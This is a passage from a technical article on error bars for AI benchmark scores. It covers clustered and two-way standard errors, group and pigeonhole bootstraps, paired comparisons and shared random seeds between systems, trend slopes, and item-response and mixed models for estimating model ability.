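| Prompt | 315 | 0.79 | 1.05 |
| Seed | 32 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Prompt and seed | 83 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The two-way variance is 1.05 + 0.10 − 0.22 = 0.93, and the standard error is 0.97 points, compared with 1.05 points from the mixed model. The two-way standard error is smaller because the formula subtracts the whole variance of a run, divided by 20, while the mixed model subtracts only the residual part. The gap shrinks as the numbers of prompts and seeds grow.

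Cameron and colleagues tested two-way clustering on the earnings of 1.4 million American women, from 50 states over 21 years. They assigned a made-up law at random to states and years, then tested whether it affected earnings. A correct test at the 5% level would show an effect in 5% of the simulations. The test showed one in 93% when the standard errors ignored the groups, in more than 17% when they were clustered by one factor, and in 8.9% with two-way clustering.

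The subtraction can make the two-way variance negative. In Cameron and colleagues' experience, this is rare and happens mainly when there are very few groups and one grouping would have been enough. In that case, they suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors. For three overlapping groupings, such as prompts, questions and seeds, the formula has seven terms. If one grouping lies entirely inside another, as when each question belongs to one passage, grouping by the larger units is enough.

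### Resampling whole groups

The bootstrap can replace the clustered formula. To use it with one grouping, the evaluator:

1. draws G groups at random from the G in the data, with replacement, so that some groups appear more than once and others not at all;
2. keeps every answer in each chosen group and calculates the average;
3. repeats this a few thousand times and uses the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error.

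Zhou and colleagues used this method to calculate their intervals for new programming problems. In the five-question example, it gives a standard error of 18 points, the same as the clustered formula gives without the factor of 5/4.

Resampling single answers instead gives 11 points, the naive figure, because it mixes the answers as if each came from a separate question. A resample almost never loses all four right answers to question 1 at once, although a new set of questions might not contain one that easy.

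Data with two overlapping groupings need a different procedure. *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) puts the data in a table, here with a row for each prompt and a column for each question. Each resample draws rows and columns separately, both with replacement, and keeps the answers where they cross. Let A be the variance due to prompts, B the variance due to questions and W the variance due to everything else. For a full table with R prompts and C questions, *Bootstrapping r-Fold Tensor Data* (Owen, 2011) gives these approximate results.

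| Method | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| True value | A/R + B/C + W/(RC) |
| Resampling single answers | (A + B + W)/(RC) |
| Resampling rows and columns | A/R + B/C + 3W/(RC) |

Resampling single answers divides every variance component by the total number of answers, although only R prompts and C questions were drawn. Resampling rows and columns treats the prompts and questions correctly but counts the remaining noise three times, because that noise also makes the row and column averages vary. The excess is usually small. With 20 prompts and 500 questions, this method gives a standard error of 2.13 points instead of the true 2.11.

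Resampling single observations can underestimate the variance by a large factor in large datasets. In Owen's example of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, the variance due to differences between films is about 56,200 times what this method would attribute to those differences.

Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for data of this kind, even in a full table. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) extends the approach to any number of overlapping groupings. The method gives every prompt, question and seed its own random weight, then weights each answer by the product of the weights that apply to it. Under fairly general conditions, this version also tends to make error bars slightly too long.

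### Too few groups

All these methods estimate the variance from differences between groups, so they are unreliable when there are few groups. Suppose an evaluator estimates benchmark accuracy from three prompts with the same number of runs each. If the prompt averages have independent, normally distributed errors, a nominal 95% interval has the following coverage.

| Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|
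| Clustered standard error, multiplier 1.96 | 75% |
| With the factor G/(G − 1) = 1.5 | 81% |
| With the factor and the t multiplier for two degrees of freedom, 4.30 | 95% |

The last interval has the right coverage but is usually too wide to be useful. Its width also varies greatly, because 95% of the estimated standard errors lie between 0.16 and 1.9 times the true one. The bootstrap can't fix this, since one resample in nine contains the same prompt three times. A mixed model has the same two degrees of freedom, and no method can estimate the prompt variance well from three prompts alone.

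Qiu also measured the coverage of the group bootstrap, on samples of 100 mathematics problems and of 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Groups in the sample | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 mathematics templates | 97% |
| 20 mathematics templates | 93% |
| 10 mathematics templates | 85% |
| 8 software repositories | 91% |
| 4 software repositories | 82% |
| 2 software repositories | 53% |
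| 1 software repository | 0% |

With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has zero width. Even the naive interval is better, with 83% coverage. Better corrections exist for small numbers of groups, but Qiu points out that they still rely on the groups in the sample.

Qiu widens the naive interval using a correlation from other data, the remedy that worked on the mathematics problems. When the correlation came from ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 94–95% for other submissions, even with only one repository. Three earlier submissions worked nearly as well. When no earlier results exist, Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. This remedy can also fail. When the score was the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, coverage was only 76% for samples from 10 templates, partly because the pilot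 gave a poor estimate of the correlation.

### Too few questions

Clustering doesn't fix the standard interval's poor coverage on small benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using that interval with fewer than a few hundred questions, though they give no exact threshold because it depends on the data. In their simulations, the interval from bootstrapping single questions performed just as badly, and it too has zero width after a perfect score.

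They tested grouped questions separately, in simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. Each group had its own accuracy, drawn at random around the system's overall accuracy, and the spread between groups varied across simulations. On small datasets, neither the naive interval nor the clustered one had the intended coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a term for the groups had the right coverage at every size.

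The Bayesian method draws 10,000 possible pairs of values for the overall accuracy and the similarity of the groups. It weights each pair by how well the pair explains the number of right answers in each group, then reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the weighted accuracies. The method assumes the same correlation within every group, so it is closer to a mixed model than to a clustered standard error. The simulations favoured this method somewhat, because they generated data from the model it assumes. Its coverage was still close to correct when the true accuracies followed a different distribution, but the simulations didn't test groups with a different correlation structure.

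*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares similar methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks and also finds that the methods that ignore the grouping give biased estimates.

### What evaluation software computes

Evaluation software often assumes independent scores unless the user specifies groups. Miller reported in 2024 that the standard error built into Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute, used the usual formula for independent scores. OpenAI's framework, Evals, used a bootstrap.

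*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a newer Python library of the same name. For answers marked right or wrong, its main interval function offers the Wilson interval and the Clopper–Pearson interval, another method for proportions. Both assume independent questions. A separate function, `cluster_ci`, resamples whole groups, and Chandrahas recommends it for repeated answers to the same question. The library's data format has a column for the attempt number, but the user still has to choose the right function.

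Cameron and colleagues note that any statistics program that computes one-way clustered standard errors can also produce two-way ones, since the user only has to run the one-way calculation three times and combine the results. Bowyer and colleagues provide Python code for their Bayesian intervals.

An evaluator who isn't sure how a tool computes the standard error can test it by entering every answer twice. The standard error will stay about the same if the tool groups answers by question, but will fall by 29% if it treats all answers as independent.

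### Choosing between GLS and a robust error bar

GLS can make the estimate itself more precise, but its weights and error bar depend on the model of V. A clustered standard error is *robust*, meaning it remains valid under many patterns of correlation, but it requires many groups.

Simulations by Cameron and colleagues show this trade-off. They estimated regression slopes by OLS and compared the two-way clustered standard errors with those from a model of V that had a variance component for each grouping. When the model was right, its intervals had close to 95% coverage even with ten groups in each direction. In the same setting, the two-way clustered intervals had coverage as low as 87%, even with a t multiplier, though it approached 95% as the number of groups increased.

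When the noise varied between observations in a way the model left out, the model's intervals never had more than 91.5% coverage, and adding groups didn't fix this. The two-way clustered intervals did better at every size and had about 93–94% coverage with 100 groups in each direction.

Many evaluations have hundreds of questions but only a few prompts or graders. The evaluator can then estimate the variance of the mean score by clustering the answers by question, and add a separate estimate of the prompt variance divided by the number of prompts. The estimate of the prompt variance can come from a mixed model or, if there are only three or four prompts, from an earlier study that used more.

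## What does correlation do to comparisons and trends?

Positive correlation between runs increases the error of their average but reduces the error of the difference between them. When two systems answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of that shared error. The same cancellation occurs in trends, such as the rise in accuracy as a system gets more computation per question.

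### Comparing two systems on the same questions

A weighted sum of scores with weights w has variance w'Vw. Suppose two scores have the same variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ.

| Quantity | Weights | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average | ½, ½ | σ²(1 + ρ)/2 |
| Difference | 1, −1 | 2σ²(1 − ρ) |

The covariance increases the variance of the average because both weights are positive, and reduces the variance of the difference because one weight is negative. At ρ = 0.6, an evaluator who ignores the correlation gets a standard error that is 21% too small for the average and 58% too large for the difference.

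As an example, suppose systems A and B each answer the same 500 questions once. The counts below are invented.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 317 | 33 | 350 |
| **A wrong** | 48 | 102 | 150 |
| **Total** | 365 | 135 | 500 |

System A scores 70% and system B 73%. The covariance of their marks is 317/500 − 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.123, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.6. The usual formula gives standard errors of 2.05 and 1.99 points for the two scores. If the systems had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.05² + 1.99²) = 2.9 points. For shared questions, Miller subtracts the covariance:

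√(2.05² + 1.99² − 2 × 0.6 × 2.05 × 1.99) = 1.8 points

The evaluator can get the same figure from a *paired* comparison, without calculating a correlation. Subtracting A's mark from B's on each question gives 500 differences of −1, 0 or 1, and the usual standard error of their average is 1.8 points. If the questions come in groups, the evaluator clusters the differences by group.

Almost all the information comes from the 81 questions that only one system got right. If the systems were equally good, each of these would be a coin toss, and B's wins minus A's wins would have a standard deviation of √81 = 9 questions, again 1.8 points. Wang shows that this calculation, the sign test, agrees closely with the paired formula and with a bootstrap over questions.

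The 95% interval for B's lead is −2.6 to 8.6 points without pairing and −0.5 to 6.5 with it. Both intervals include zero, so the evaluator can't yet say which system is better. A 3-point lead would be significant with about 700 questions if the evaluator pairs the two systems' scores, and with more than 1,700 otherwise.

Pairing requires both systems' marks on each question, or at least the correlation between them. Two separately published scores with their standard errors aren't enough, so Miller recommends publishing paired differences and correlations as well. Pairing removes only the error that affects both systems equally, so it doesn't remove a judge's preference for one of them.

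### Why repeated runs help a comparison more than a score

Repeating runs makes a single system's score only slightly more precise when most of the variance comes from the choice of questions, as Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems. A paired comparison removes much of that variance, so randomness in the answers makes up a larger share of the rest.

To see how much larger, let B and W again be the parts of a mark's variance that come from the question and from the answer, and suppose they are the same for both systems. Let r be the correlation between the two systems' chances of answering each question correctly. With N questions and n independent runs per system,

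variance of the difference = [2B(1 − r) + 2W/n]/N

Repetition can reduce this variance by at most a factor of 1 + W/[B(1 − r)], compared with 1 + W/B for a single score. If r is 0.9, the second term is ten times as large as it is for a single score.

In the example, suppose three quarters of each mark's variance comes from the question. A correlation of 0.6 between marks then implies r = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, because the random parts of the two systems' answers are independent. The table gives the standard errors in points.

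| Estimate | 1 run | 5 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of system A | 2.05 | 1.83 | 1.77 |
| Difference between A and B | 1.81 | 1.28 | 1.11 |

Five runs reduce the standard error of A's accuracy by 11% and the standard error of the difference between A and B by 29%. If B still led by 3 points after five runs each, the interval would be 0.5 to 5.5 points, which excludes zero.

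These figures are for generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, difficulty adds no error to either score, so pairing has nothing to cancel. The standard error of the difference is 1.4 points with one run each and keeps shrinking as the evaluator adds runs.

Miller makes a similar calculation for an evaluation of 198 questions, assuming that each system's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that r is 0.5. The smallest difference that the evaluation would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. Under these assumptions, however, the question part of the variance should be 1/12 instead of the 1/9 that Miller uses. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repetition helps slightly more than Miller calculated.

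### Noise in real comparisons

Wang measured how much of the variance of a difference comes from answer sampling (*prediction noise*) and how much from question sampling (*data noise*), using more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings across many benchmarks. Wang calls the two together *total noise*.

Wang's *all-pairs* method calculates the paired standard error for every pair of models on a benchmark and plots it against accuracy. One answer per question is enough to measure the total noise, but separating the noise into its components requires several answers per question.

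In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers, so averaging many answers could more than halve the total standard error. The gap was wider for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, where the questions contributed about one sixth as much as the answers. The models differed by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and by 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints (versions of each model saved during training).

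Pairing and averaging work best together because each removes a different part of the noise. If the evaluator does neither, two typical models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Doing either one reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Whether prediction noise or data noise is larger depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.3, so the difference between their results and Wang's is probably due to temperature as well as pairing. An evaluator should measure both kinds of noise before running many repetitions.

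With only a few answers per question, the evaluator must subtract both systems' leftover answer noise from the apparent data noise, as for a single score. On MATH500, with five answers per problem, the estimate of the paired data variance had a typical error of 70% without this subtraction, even in resamples of 2,000 problems.

Wang also found that total noise is predictable. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score, as the formula 2σ²(1 − ρ) implies when the correlation between marks is 0.5. In the worked example, this rule would give 2.0 points instead of 1.8. The rule is convenient for checking published scores that lack marks for each question, but it fails in some cases. For example, it underestimates the noise for models near chance level on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, because their marks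 are less correlated.

Averaging more answers gives a more precise estimate of the difference in expected score, but that may not be the difference that matters to users. In an example from Wang, one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance. If users take the majority answer from many attempts, both models reach 100%. In another example, model A has a 10% chance on every question, while model B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Model B has the higher average, but if users can check answers and keep trying, model A eventually solves every question and model B still solves only half. With enough averaging, even a difference too small to matter can also become statistically significant.

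### Comparing more than two systems

A mixed model with a fixed accuracy for each system can compare all 15 pairs on a six-system leaderboard at once. Mandujano Reyes applied this method to six open language models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, using their recorded answers to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The questions covered 14 subjects, and the models' accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%.

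The choice of random effects determined whether pairing made the model's comparisons more precise. An effect shared by all the systems cancels out of the differences between them. Only the residual variance remains, so the standard error of a difference is √(2 × residual variance/N).

| Random effects | Residual variance | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 0.183 | 1.57 points |
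| Subject and question | 0.127 | 1.30 points |

With subject effects alone, the mixed model treats two systems' marks on the same question like marks on any two questions in that subject, so differences in difficulty within a subject count as noise in the comparison. Adding an effect for each question removes that noise. The 15 paired standard errors, calculated directly from the marks, also average 1.30 points. They range from 1.13 to 1.40. The lowest is for Yi-6B and its chat version, because closely related models tend to succeed on the same questions. The mixed model has a single residual variance, so it gives every pair the same standard error.

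Testing 15 pairs also raises the chance of a false positive. A test at the 5% level finds a difference between two equally good systems 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good systems on 400 shared questions, and at least one of the six paired tests gave a false positive in 19% of the simulations. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

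Among the six real models, five pairs differed at the 5% level, whether or not the tests were paired. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.33%, three of the five differences remained significant in the paired tests, but only two did in the mixed model. The third was Mistral-7B-v0.1's 3.8-point lead over Yi-6B. Under the mixed model, the probability of such a large gap between equally good models was 0.34%, just above the threshold. The two methods' standard errors for this pair differ by only 0.03 points, so the evidence is nearly the same under both. A leaderboard that reported only whether a difference was significant would hide that similarity.

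### Giving both systems the same random numbers

Comparing two systems on the same questions doesn't remove the noise from sampling their answers. An evaluator can reduce this noise too by using the same random numbers to sample both systems' answers, a technique called *common random numbers*.

| | Independent draws | Same random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Only B right | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Only A right | 0.18 | 0 |
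| Average difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.45 | 0.09 |

With the sampler described earlier, any draw that makes A answer correctly also makes B answer correctly, because B gives the right answer a higher probability. The average difference stays the same, but its variance falls by four fifths. Each system's answers have the same distribution as before, so the method doesn't bias either score.

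Sharing the random numbers reduces the variance if it makes the two systems' marks on the same question positively correlated. It has no effect if the correlation is zero and increases the variance if the correlation is negative. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* measured the reduction in samples needed for the same precision, using several families of open models. On computer science questions from MMLU, comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, and was essentially zero for very different models. Among pairs of Qwen models, about 61% had a reduction of at least 10% on GSM8K, and about 32% did on HumanEval.

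The method requires control of the sampler and models that share a token vocabulary, so it suits a developer comparing versions of one model better than an outsider comparing rival products. Each question should also have its own seed, shared by both systems, because using one seed for a whole run would correlate the results across questions.

Long answers offer more chances for two systems to diverge. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended answers from a small Qwen model and three versions of it saved during further training. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. With 16 answers per prompt, sharing the random numbers for each token reduced the standard error of the score differences by 12–17% compared with independent sampling.

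A stronger method reduced the standard error to 72–77%, which is equivalent to collecting about 1.7 to 1.9 times as many answers. This method draws a complete answer from the original model, and a later version reuses it with probability min(1, p₁/p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are the answer's probabilities under the original and later models. If the answer isn't reused, the method draws a new one from the answers that are more probable under the later model than under the original. The two models then give the same answer as often as possible, while each keeps its correct distribution. These standard errors apply to a fixed set of prompts and judge scores, so they exclude variation from the choice of prompts and the judge's randomness.

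A seed can also control much more than the choice of words. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) used shared seeds to train simulated governments with and without a universal basic income. The results for the two policies had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 across 22 seeds. If two sets of results have equal variances and correlation ρ, R paired runs estimate their difference as precisely as R/(1 − ρ) independent ones, so the gain is large when ρ is close to 1. In one comparison, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while the interval that treated the runs as independent ran from −0.097 to 0.018 and included zero.

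Sharing random numbers doesn't bias differences in average scores, but it can change a *win rate*, the share of questions on which a judge prefers one system's answer, because a win rate depends on which answers are compared with each other. In the true-or-false example, A beats B 18% of the time with independent draws and never with shared ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* shows that sharing random numbers can alter the ranking of three or more systems, even with unlimited data. An evaluator who reports win rates should say how the systems' random numbers were related.

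### Slopes and trends

A slope is also a kind of difference, because it compares scores at high and low values of some quantity. Suppose an evaluator tests one system with six token budgets, which limit how much it can write before answering. Each budget is twice the previous one, and every run uses the same questions. The gain per doubling is the slope of accuracy against the logarithm of the budget. If x counts the doublings from the middle of the range, it takes the values −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and

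slope = Σxₖyₖ/Σxₖ²

where Σxₖ² = 17.5. The values of x add up to zero, so an error common to all six runs cancels. With equal variances σ² and equal correlations ρ,

variance of the average = σ²(1 + 5ρ)/6

variance of the slope = σ²(1 − ρ)/17.5

The table gives the standard errors for σ = 2 points and ρ = 0.6. The last row is for the predicted accuracy at a budget two doublings beyond the largest one tested, assuming the trend stays straight.

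| Estimate | True value | Naive, known σ | Naive, σ from residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 1.63 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Gain per doubling | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Prediction | 2.13 | 2.30 | 1.46 |

An evaluator who knows σ but ignores the correlation understates the standard error of the average by a factor of 2 and overstates that of the slope by a factor of 1.6. Most regression software instead estimates σ from the residuals. Like the spread between runs, the residuals do not include the shared error, so their variance estimates σ²(1 − ρ) rather than σ². This gives the correct standard error for the slope but understates that of the average even more. It also understates the standard error of the prediction, which depends on the height of the line as well as its slope. Generalised least squares would fit the same line as ordinary regression here, because the correlations are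 equal.

Equal correlations are a strong assumption. Runs with similar budgets may agree more than runs with very different ones, since some questions benefit much more than others from longer reasoning. Suppose the correlation falls in equal steps from 0.83 between neighbouring budgets to 0.14 between the smallest and largest, which keeps the average at 0.6. The true standard error of the slope is then 0.54 points, larger than either naive figure. The residual-based figure is typically about 0.20, because errors that rise or fall steadily with the budget look like part of the trend.

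If the marks for each question are available, the evaluator doesn't need to assume any pattern of correlation between budgets. They can fit a separate slope to each of the 500 questions. The average of these slopes is the overall slope, and their standard deviation divided by √500 is its standard error. This extends the paired comparison to six runs, and it requires only that the questions are independent and that the runs share no other source of error.

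Trends across models benefit from the same cancellation. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models have somewhat smaller error bars because the models attempt the same tasks and their results are correlated. METR considers the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, more important than any single model's value.

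Some errors in the human times also cancel out of this trend. According to METR, different conventions for measuring those times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. If a different convention raised every horizon by 25%, the doubling time would stay the same, and the trend would reach any given horizon only about two months earlier. An error confined to long tasks wouldn't cancel, because it would mainly affect the horizons of the most capable recent models. Most of METR's longer tasks had no human baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

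## Does the correction carry over to latent ability and other fitted parameters?

Evaluators often report AI capability as a parameter of a curve fitted to right-or-wrong answers, such as a system's ability or the length of task it can complete, rather than as an average score. Correlated answers make the naive error bars of these parameters too short, just as they do for averages. Clustered standard errors and the group bootstrap still correct the error bars. Generalised least squares works only as an approximation here, because the covariance matrix now depends on the accuracy the evaluator is trying to estimate.

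### Why right-or-wrong answers need a different model

The linear models used so far add effects in percentage points. If a better prompt raises one system's accuracy by 5 points, they predict that it would raise another's from 98% to 103%. The variance of a mark also changes with the accuracy p. It is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. The evaluator therefore needs to know the accuracy before writing down the V used to estimate it, which is the same circularity that caused Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle.

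For averages of several hundred answers under similar conditions, linear GLS is usually good enough. It becomes unreliable when accuracy is close to 0 or 100%, or when the runs differ widely in accuracy.

The usual remedy is to add effects on the scale of *log-odds*, log[p/(1 − p)], which runs from minus infinity to infinity. An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises an accuracy of 50% to 62%, but raises 95% only to 97%. A *logistic mixed model* uses this scale for both fixed quantities and random effects:

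log[p/(1 − p)] = θ − bᵢ + uⱼ

Here p is the probability that the system answers question i correctly under prompt j, θ is the system's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty and uⱼ is the prompt's effect. The usual assumptions are that difficulties and prompt effects are normally distributed and that answers are independent once both are known.

One way to fit the model shows its link with GLS.

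1. Start with a guess at the probability p of each answer being right.
2. Replace each mark x, which is 0 or 1, with a working value equal to the current log-odds plus (x − p)/[p(1 − p)]. The error of this value has a variance of about 1/[p(1 − p)].
3. Apply GLS to the working values. The covariance matrix has these variances on its diagonal, plus the variance components for shared questions and prompts wherever two answers share them.
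4. Calculate new probabilities from the result and repeat until they stop changing.

This method tends to underestimate the variance components when each question or prompt has only a few answers. Most programs now approximate the likelihood more directly.

An ability θ on the log-odds scale doesn't convert directly into generalised accuracy, which also depends on the spread of question difficulty. If θ is 1 and the average difficulty is 0, the system has a 73% chance on a question of average difficulty. But if difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its average accuracy over all questions is only 65%, because it loses more on the hard questions than it gains on the easy ones.

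### The standard error of an ability

Psychologists who design tests use a close relative of this model. In *item response theory*, each question has its own difficulty, which the analyst estimates from the answers of many test-takers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, apply two such models to language models. The Rasch model gives the probability of a right answer as

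Pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − bᵢ))

The two-parameter model multiplies θ − bᵢ by a discrimination aᵢ, which measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones.

To estimate θ in the Rasch model when the difficulties are known, we choose the value that makes the observed answers most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

Σ(xᵢ − Pᵢ) = 0

so the expected number of right answers must equal the actual number. The slope of this sum with respect to θ is −ΣPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). Without the minus sign, this is the Fisher information, I, and if the answers are independent,

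standard error of θ = 1/√I

Forty questions that the system answers correctly half the time carry 40 × 0.25 = 10 units of information, so the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.32, which near 50% corresponds to 8 percentage points of accuracy. Forty questions that it answers correctly 98% of the time carry only 0.78 units, and the standard error is 1.13. An evaluator therefore learns little about ability from very easy or very hard questions. In the two-parameter model, each question's information is aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), so a question with twice the discrimination carries four times as much information at the same accuracy.

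### When questions stand or fall together

Suppose the 40 questions form ten groups of four, and the system always gets all four questions in a group right or all four wrong. The estimate of θ is the same as before, but the test contains only ten independent pieces of evidence. The information is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, and the standard error is 0.63, twice the naive value.

For partial dependence, the clustered formula from linear regression has a direct counterpart:

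variance of θ = [U₁² + U₂² + … + U_G²]/I²

U_g is the sum of xᵢ − Pᵢ over the questions in group g. When every question has the same accuracy and every group has the same size, the correction on average multiplies the naive variance by the usual design effect. With groups of four, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard error from 0.32 to 0.36, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 0.44.

Only the correlation left over after the model accounts for ability and difficulty matters here. If a reading passage is hard for every system, its questions have high difficulties. Dependence arises when one system misreads a passage that others of similar ability understand. Psychometricians call a group of questions like this a *testlet* and model it with an extra random effect for each combination of test-taker and group. Without that term, dependence can inflate the discrimination estimates in a two-parameter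 model, since questions that share a passage predict one another well. Overestimating the discrimination aᵢ by 20% inflates the apparent information by 44%.

Jo and Wilson argue that this matters less for AI, because generative models make independent errors across questions. Ali's experiments support them on answer sampling, since separately seeded answers showed no detectable correlation. But those experiments repeated the same questions with the same model, so they couldn't show whether a system is unusually weak on a whole group of questions.

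Jo and Wilson themselves describe one kind of dependence. A benchmark's author tends to phrase all the questions in a similar way, so the effects of phrasing may not average out. They compared original and reworded versions of eight tasks on seven small open models and found a systematic difference in accuracy in 38 of the 56 task-model combinations. The largest differences were about 15 points, and they went in both directions.

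Jo and Wilson's adaptive test can overstate how much information it has collected. It repeatedly chooses the question that carries the most information at the current estimate of θ, and it needed only 4–27% of each benchmark's questions to reach standard errors comparable to those from the full set. However, its formula multiplies a question's information by the number of rewordings, which was 20 in the experiments. If a question is harder for a system than its ability predicts, most of the rewordings will probably be harder too. If the correlation that remains between rewordings after accounting for ability were 0.3, the design effect would be 6.7 and the true standard error 2.6 times the reported one. Some of the saving in questions may therefore not be real. Their other method, a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, avoids this problem.

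### How NIST's mixed models narrow the intervals

Keller and colleagues fitted logistic mixed models to answers from their 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. For generalised accuracy on GPQA Diamond, averaging several attempts per question gave narrower intervals than the usual formula, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The accuracy estimates were similar.

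The mixed model's further gain has to come from its assumptions, because an evaluator who assumes nothing about how difficulty varies can't do much better than the average score. As an extreme case, suppose a system always solves the easier half of a population of questions and never the rest. With 198 questions, the standard error of its average score is 0.5/√198, or 3.6 points. Now suppose we know from other systems' answers exactly how hard each question is, and that difficulty is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The average difficulty of the sample then has a standard error of s/√198. Near the middle of a normal distribution, a shift of that size moves about 0.4/√198 of the questions past the system's limit, so the standard error of its estimated accuracy falls to 2.8 points.

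The gain disappears if the assumption is wrong. For example, if most questions were either trivial or nearly impossible, assuming a normal distribution would give the wrong estimate of how many lie close to the system's limit. NIST therefore claims the extra efficiency only for models that are "well specified". The usual assumptions are that difficulties are normally distributed, that effects add up on the log-odds scale, and that answers are independent once the model has accounted for its random effects. Leaving out a shared passage or prompt violates the independence assumption and makes the interval too short.

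Mixed models allow some checks. The estimated difficulties on GPQA Diamond were higher for chemistry than for physics or biology, which suggests that the mixed model should allow for differences between subjects. The estimates had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels, so an evaluator who used those labels instead of the estimates would get misleading ability estimates.

### Partial pooling when there are few runs

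A mixed model can also estimate accuracy in each of several domains, such as coding and reasoning. It uses *partial pooling*, which pulls each domain's estimate towards the average of all the domains, and pulls hardest where there is least data. If domains differ with variance τ² and a domain's own score has error variance s², then

weight on the domain's own score = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose a system averages 70% across many domains, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them, and scores 60% in a new one.

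| Answers in the new domain | Standard error without pooling | Weight on own score | Pooled estimate | Standard error with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 0.19 | 68.1 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 0.86 | 61.4 | 1.9 |

With 20 answers, most of the estimate comes from the other domains. This halves the typical error, but a system with an unusual weakness in the new domain will look better than it is. If the 20 answers are four runs on five questions, they are correlated, so s² is larger than the usual formula gives, and a model that treats them as independent puts too much weight on the domain's own score.

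*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software framework for such models from the UK AI Security Institute. The framework nests repeated answers within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. Because the models are Bayesian, the evaluator must also choose a *prior* for each unknown, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. The paper compares the framework with simpler methods in three examples.

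In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions once each. Luettgau and colleagues report that the usual error bars were much narrower than those from HiBayES. But their usual error bars show one standard error, while the HiBayES bars show 95% intervals. The two methods agree when compared at the same confidence level.

| Domain | Accuracy | HiBayES 95% interval | Usual 95% interval |
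|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 47% | 44–49% | 44–50% |
| Reasoning | 84% | 83–85% | 83–85% |

We should expect this, because the model in this example uses the total number of right answers in each domain and treats the questions as independent. For instance, it has no term for reading passages, although RACE-H supplied about half the reasoning questions.

The methods do differ on overall accuracy. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning, while HiBayES gives an estimate midway between the two domains. An evaluator could get a figure similar to the HiBayES estimate by averaging the two domain scores. The choice between the two figures depends on whether every question or every domain should count equally, and has little to do with correlation.

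The example also shows how much a prior can matter. HiBayES's prior for the spread between domains implies a typical deviation of 0.1 or less in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The real gap between coding and reasoning was 1.8 in log-odds. Thousands of answers are enough to outweigh the prior, but with only 20 in each domain, it would pull both estimates most of the way to a common value.

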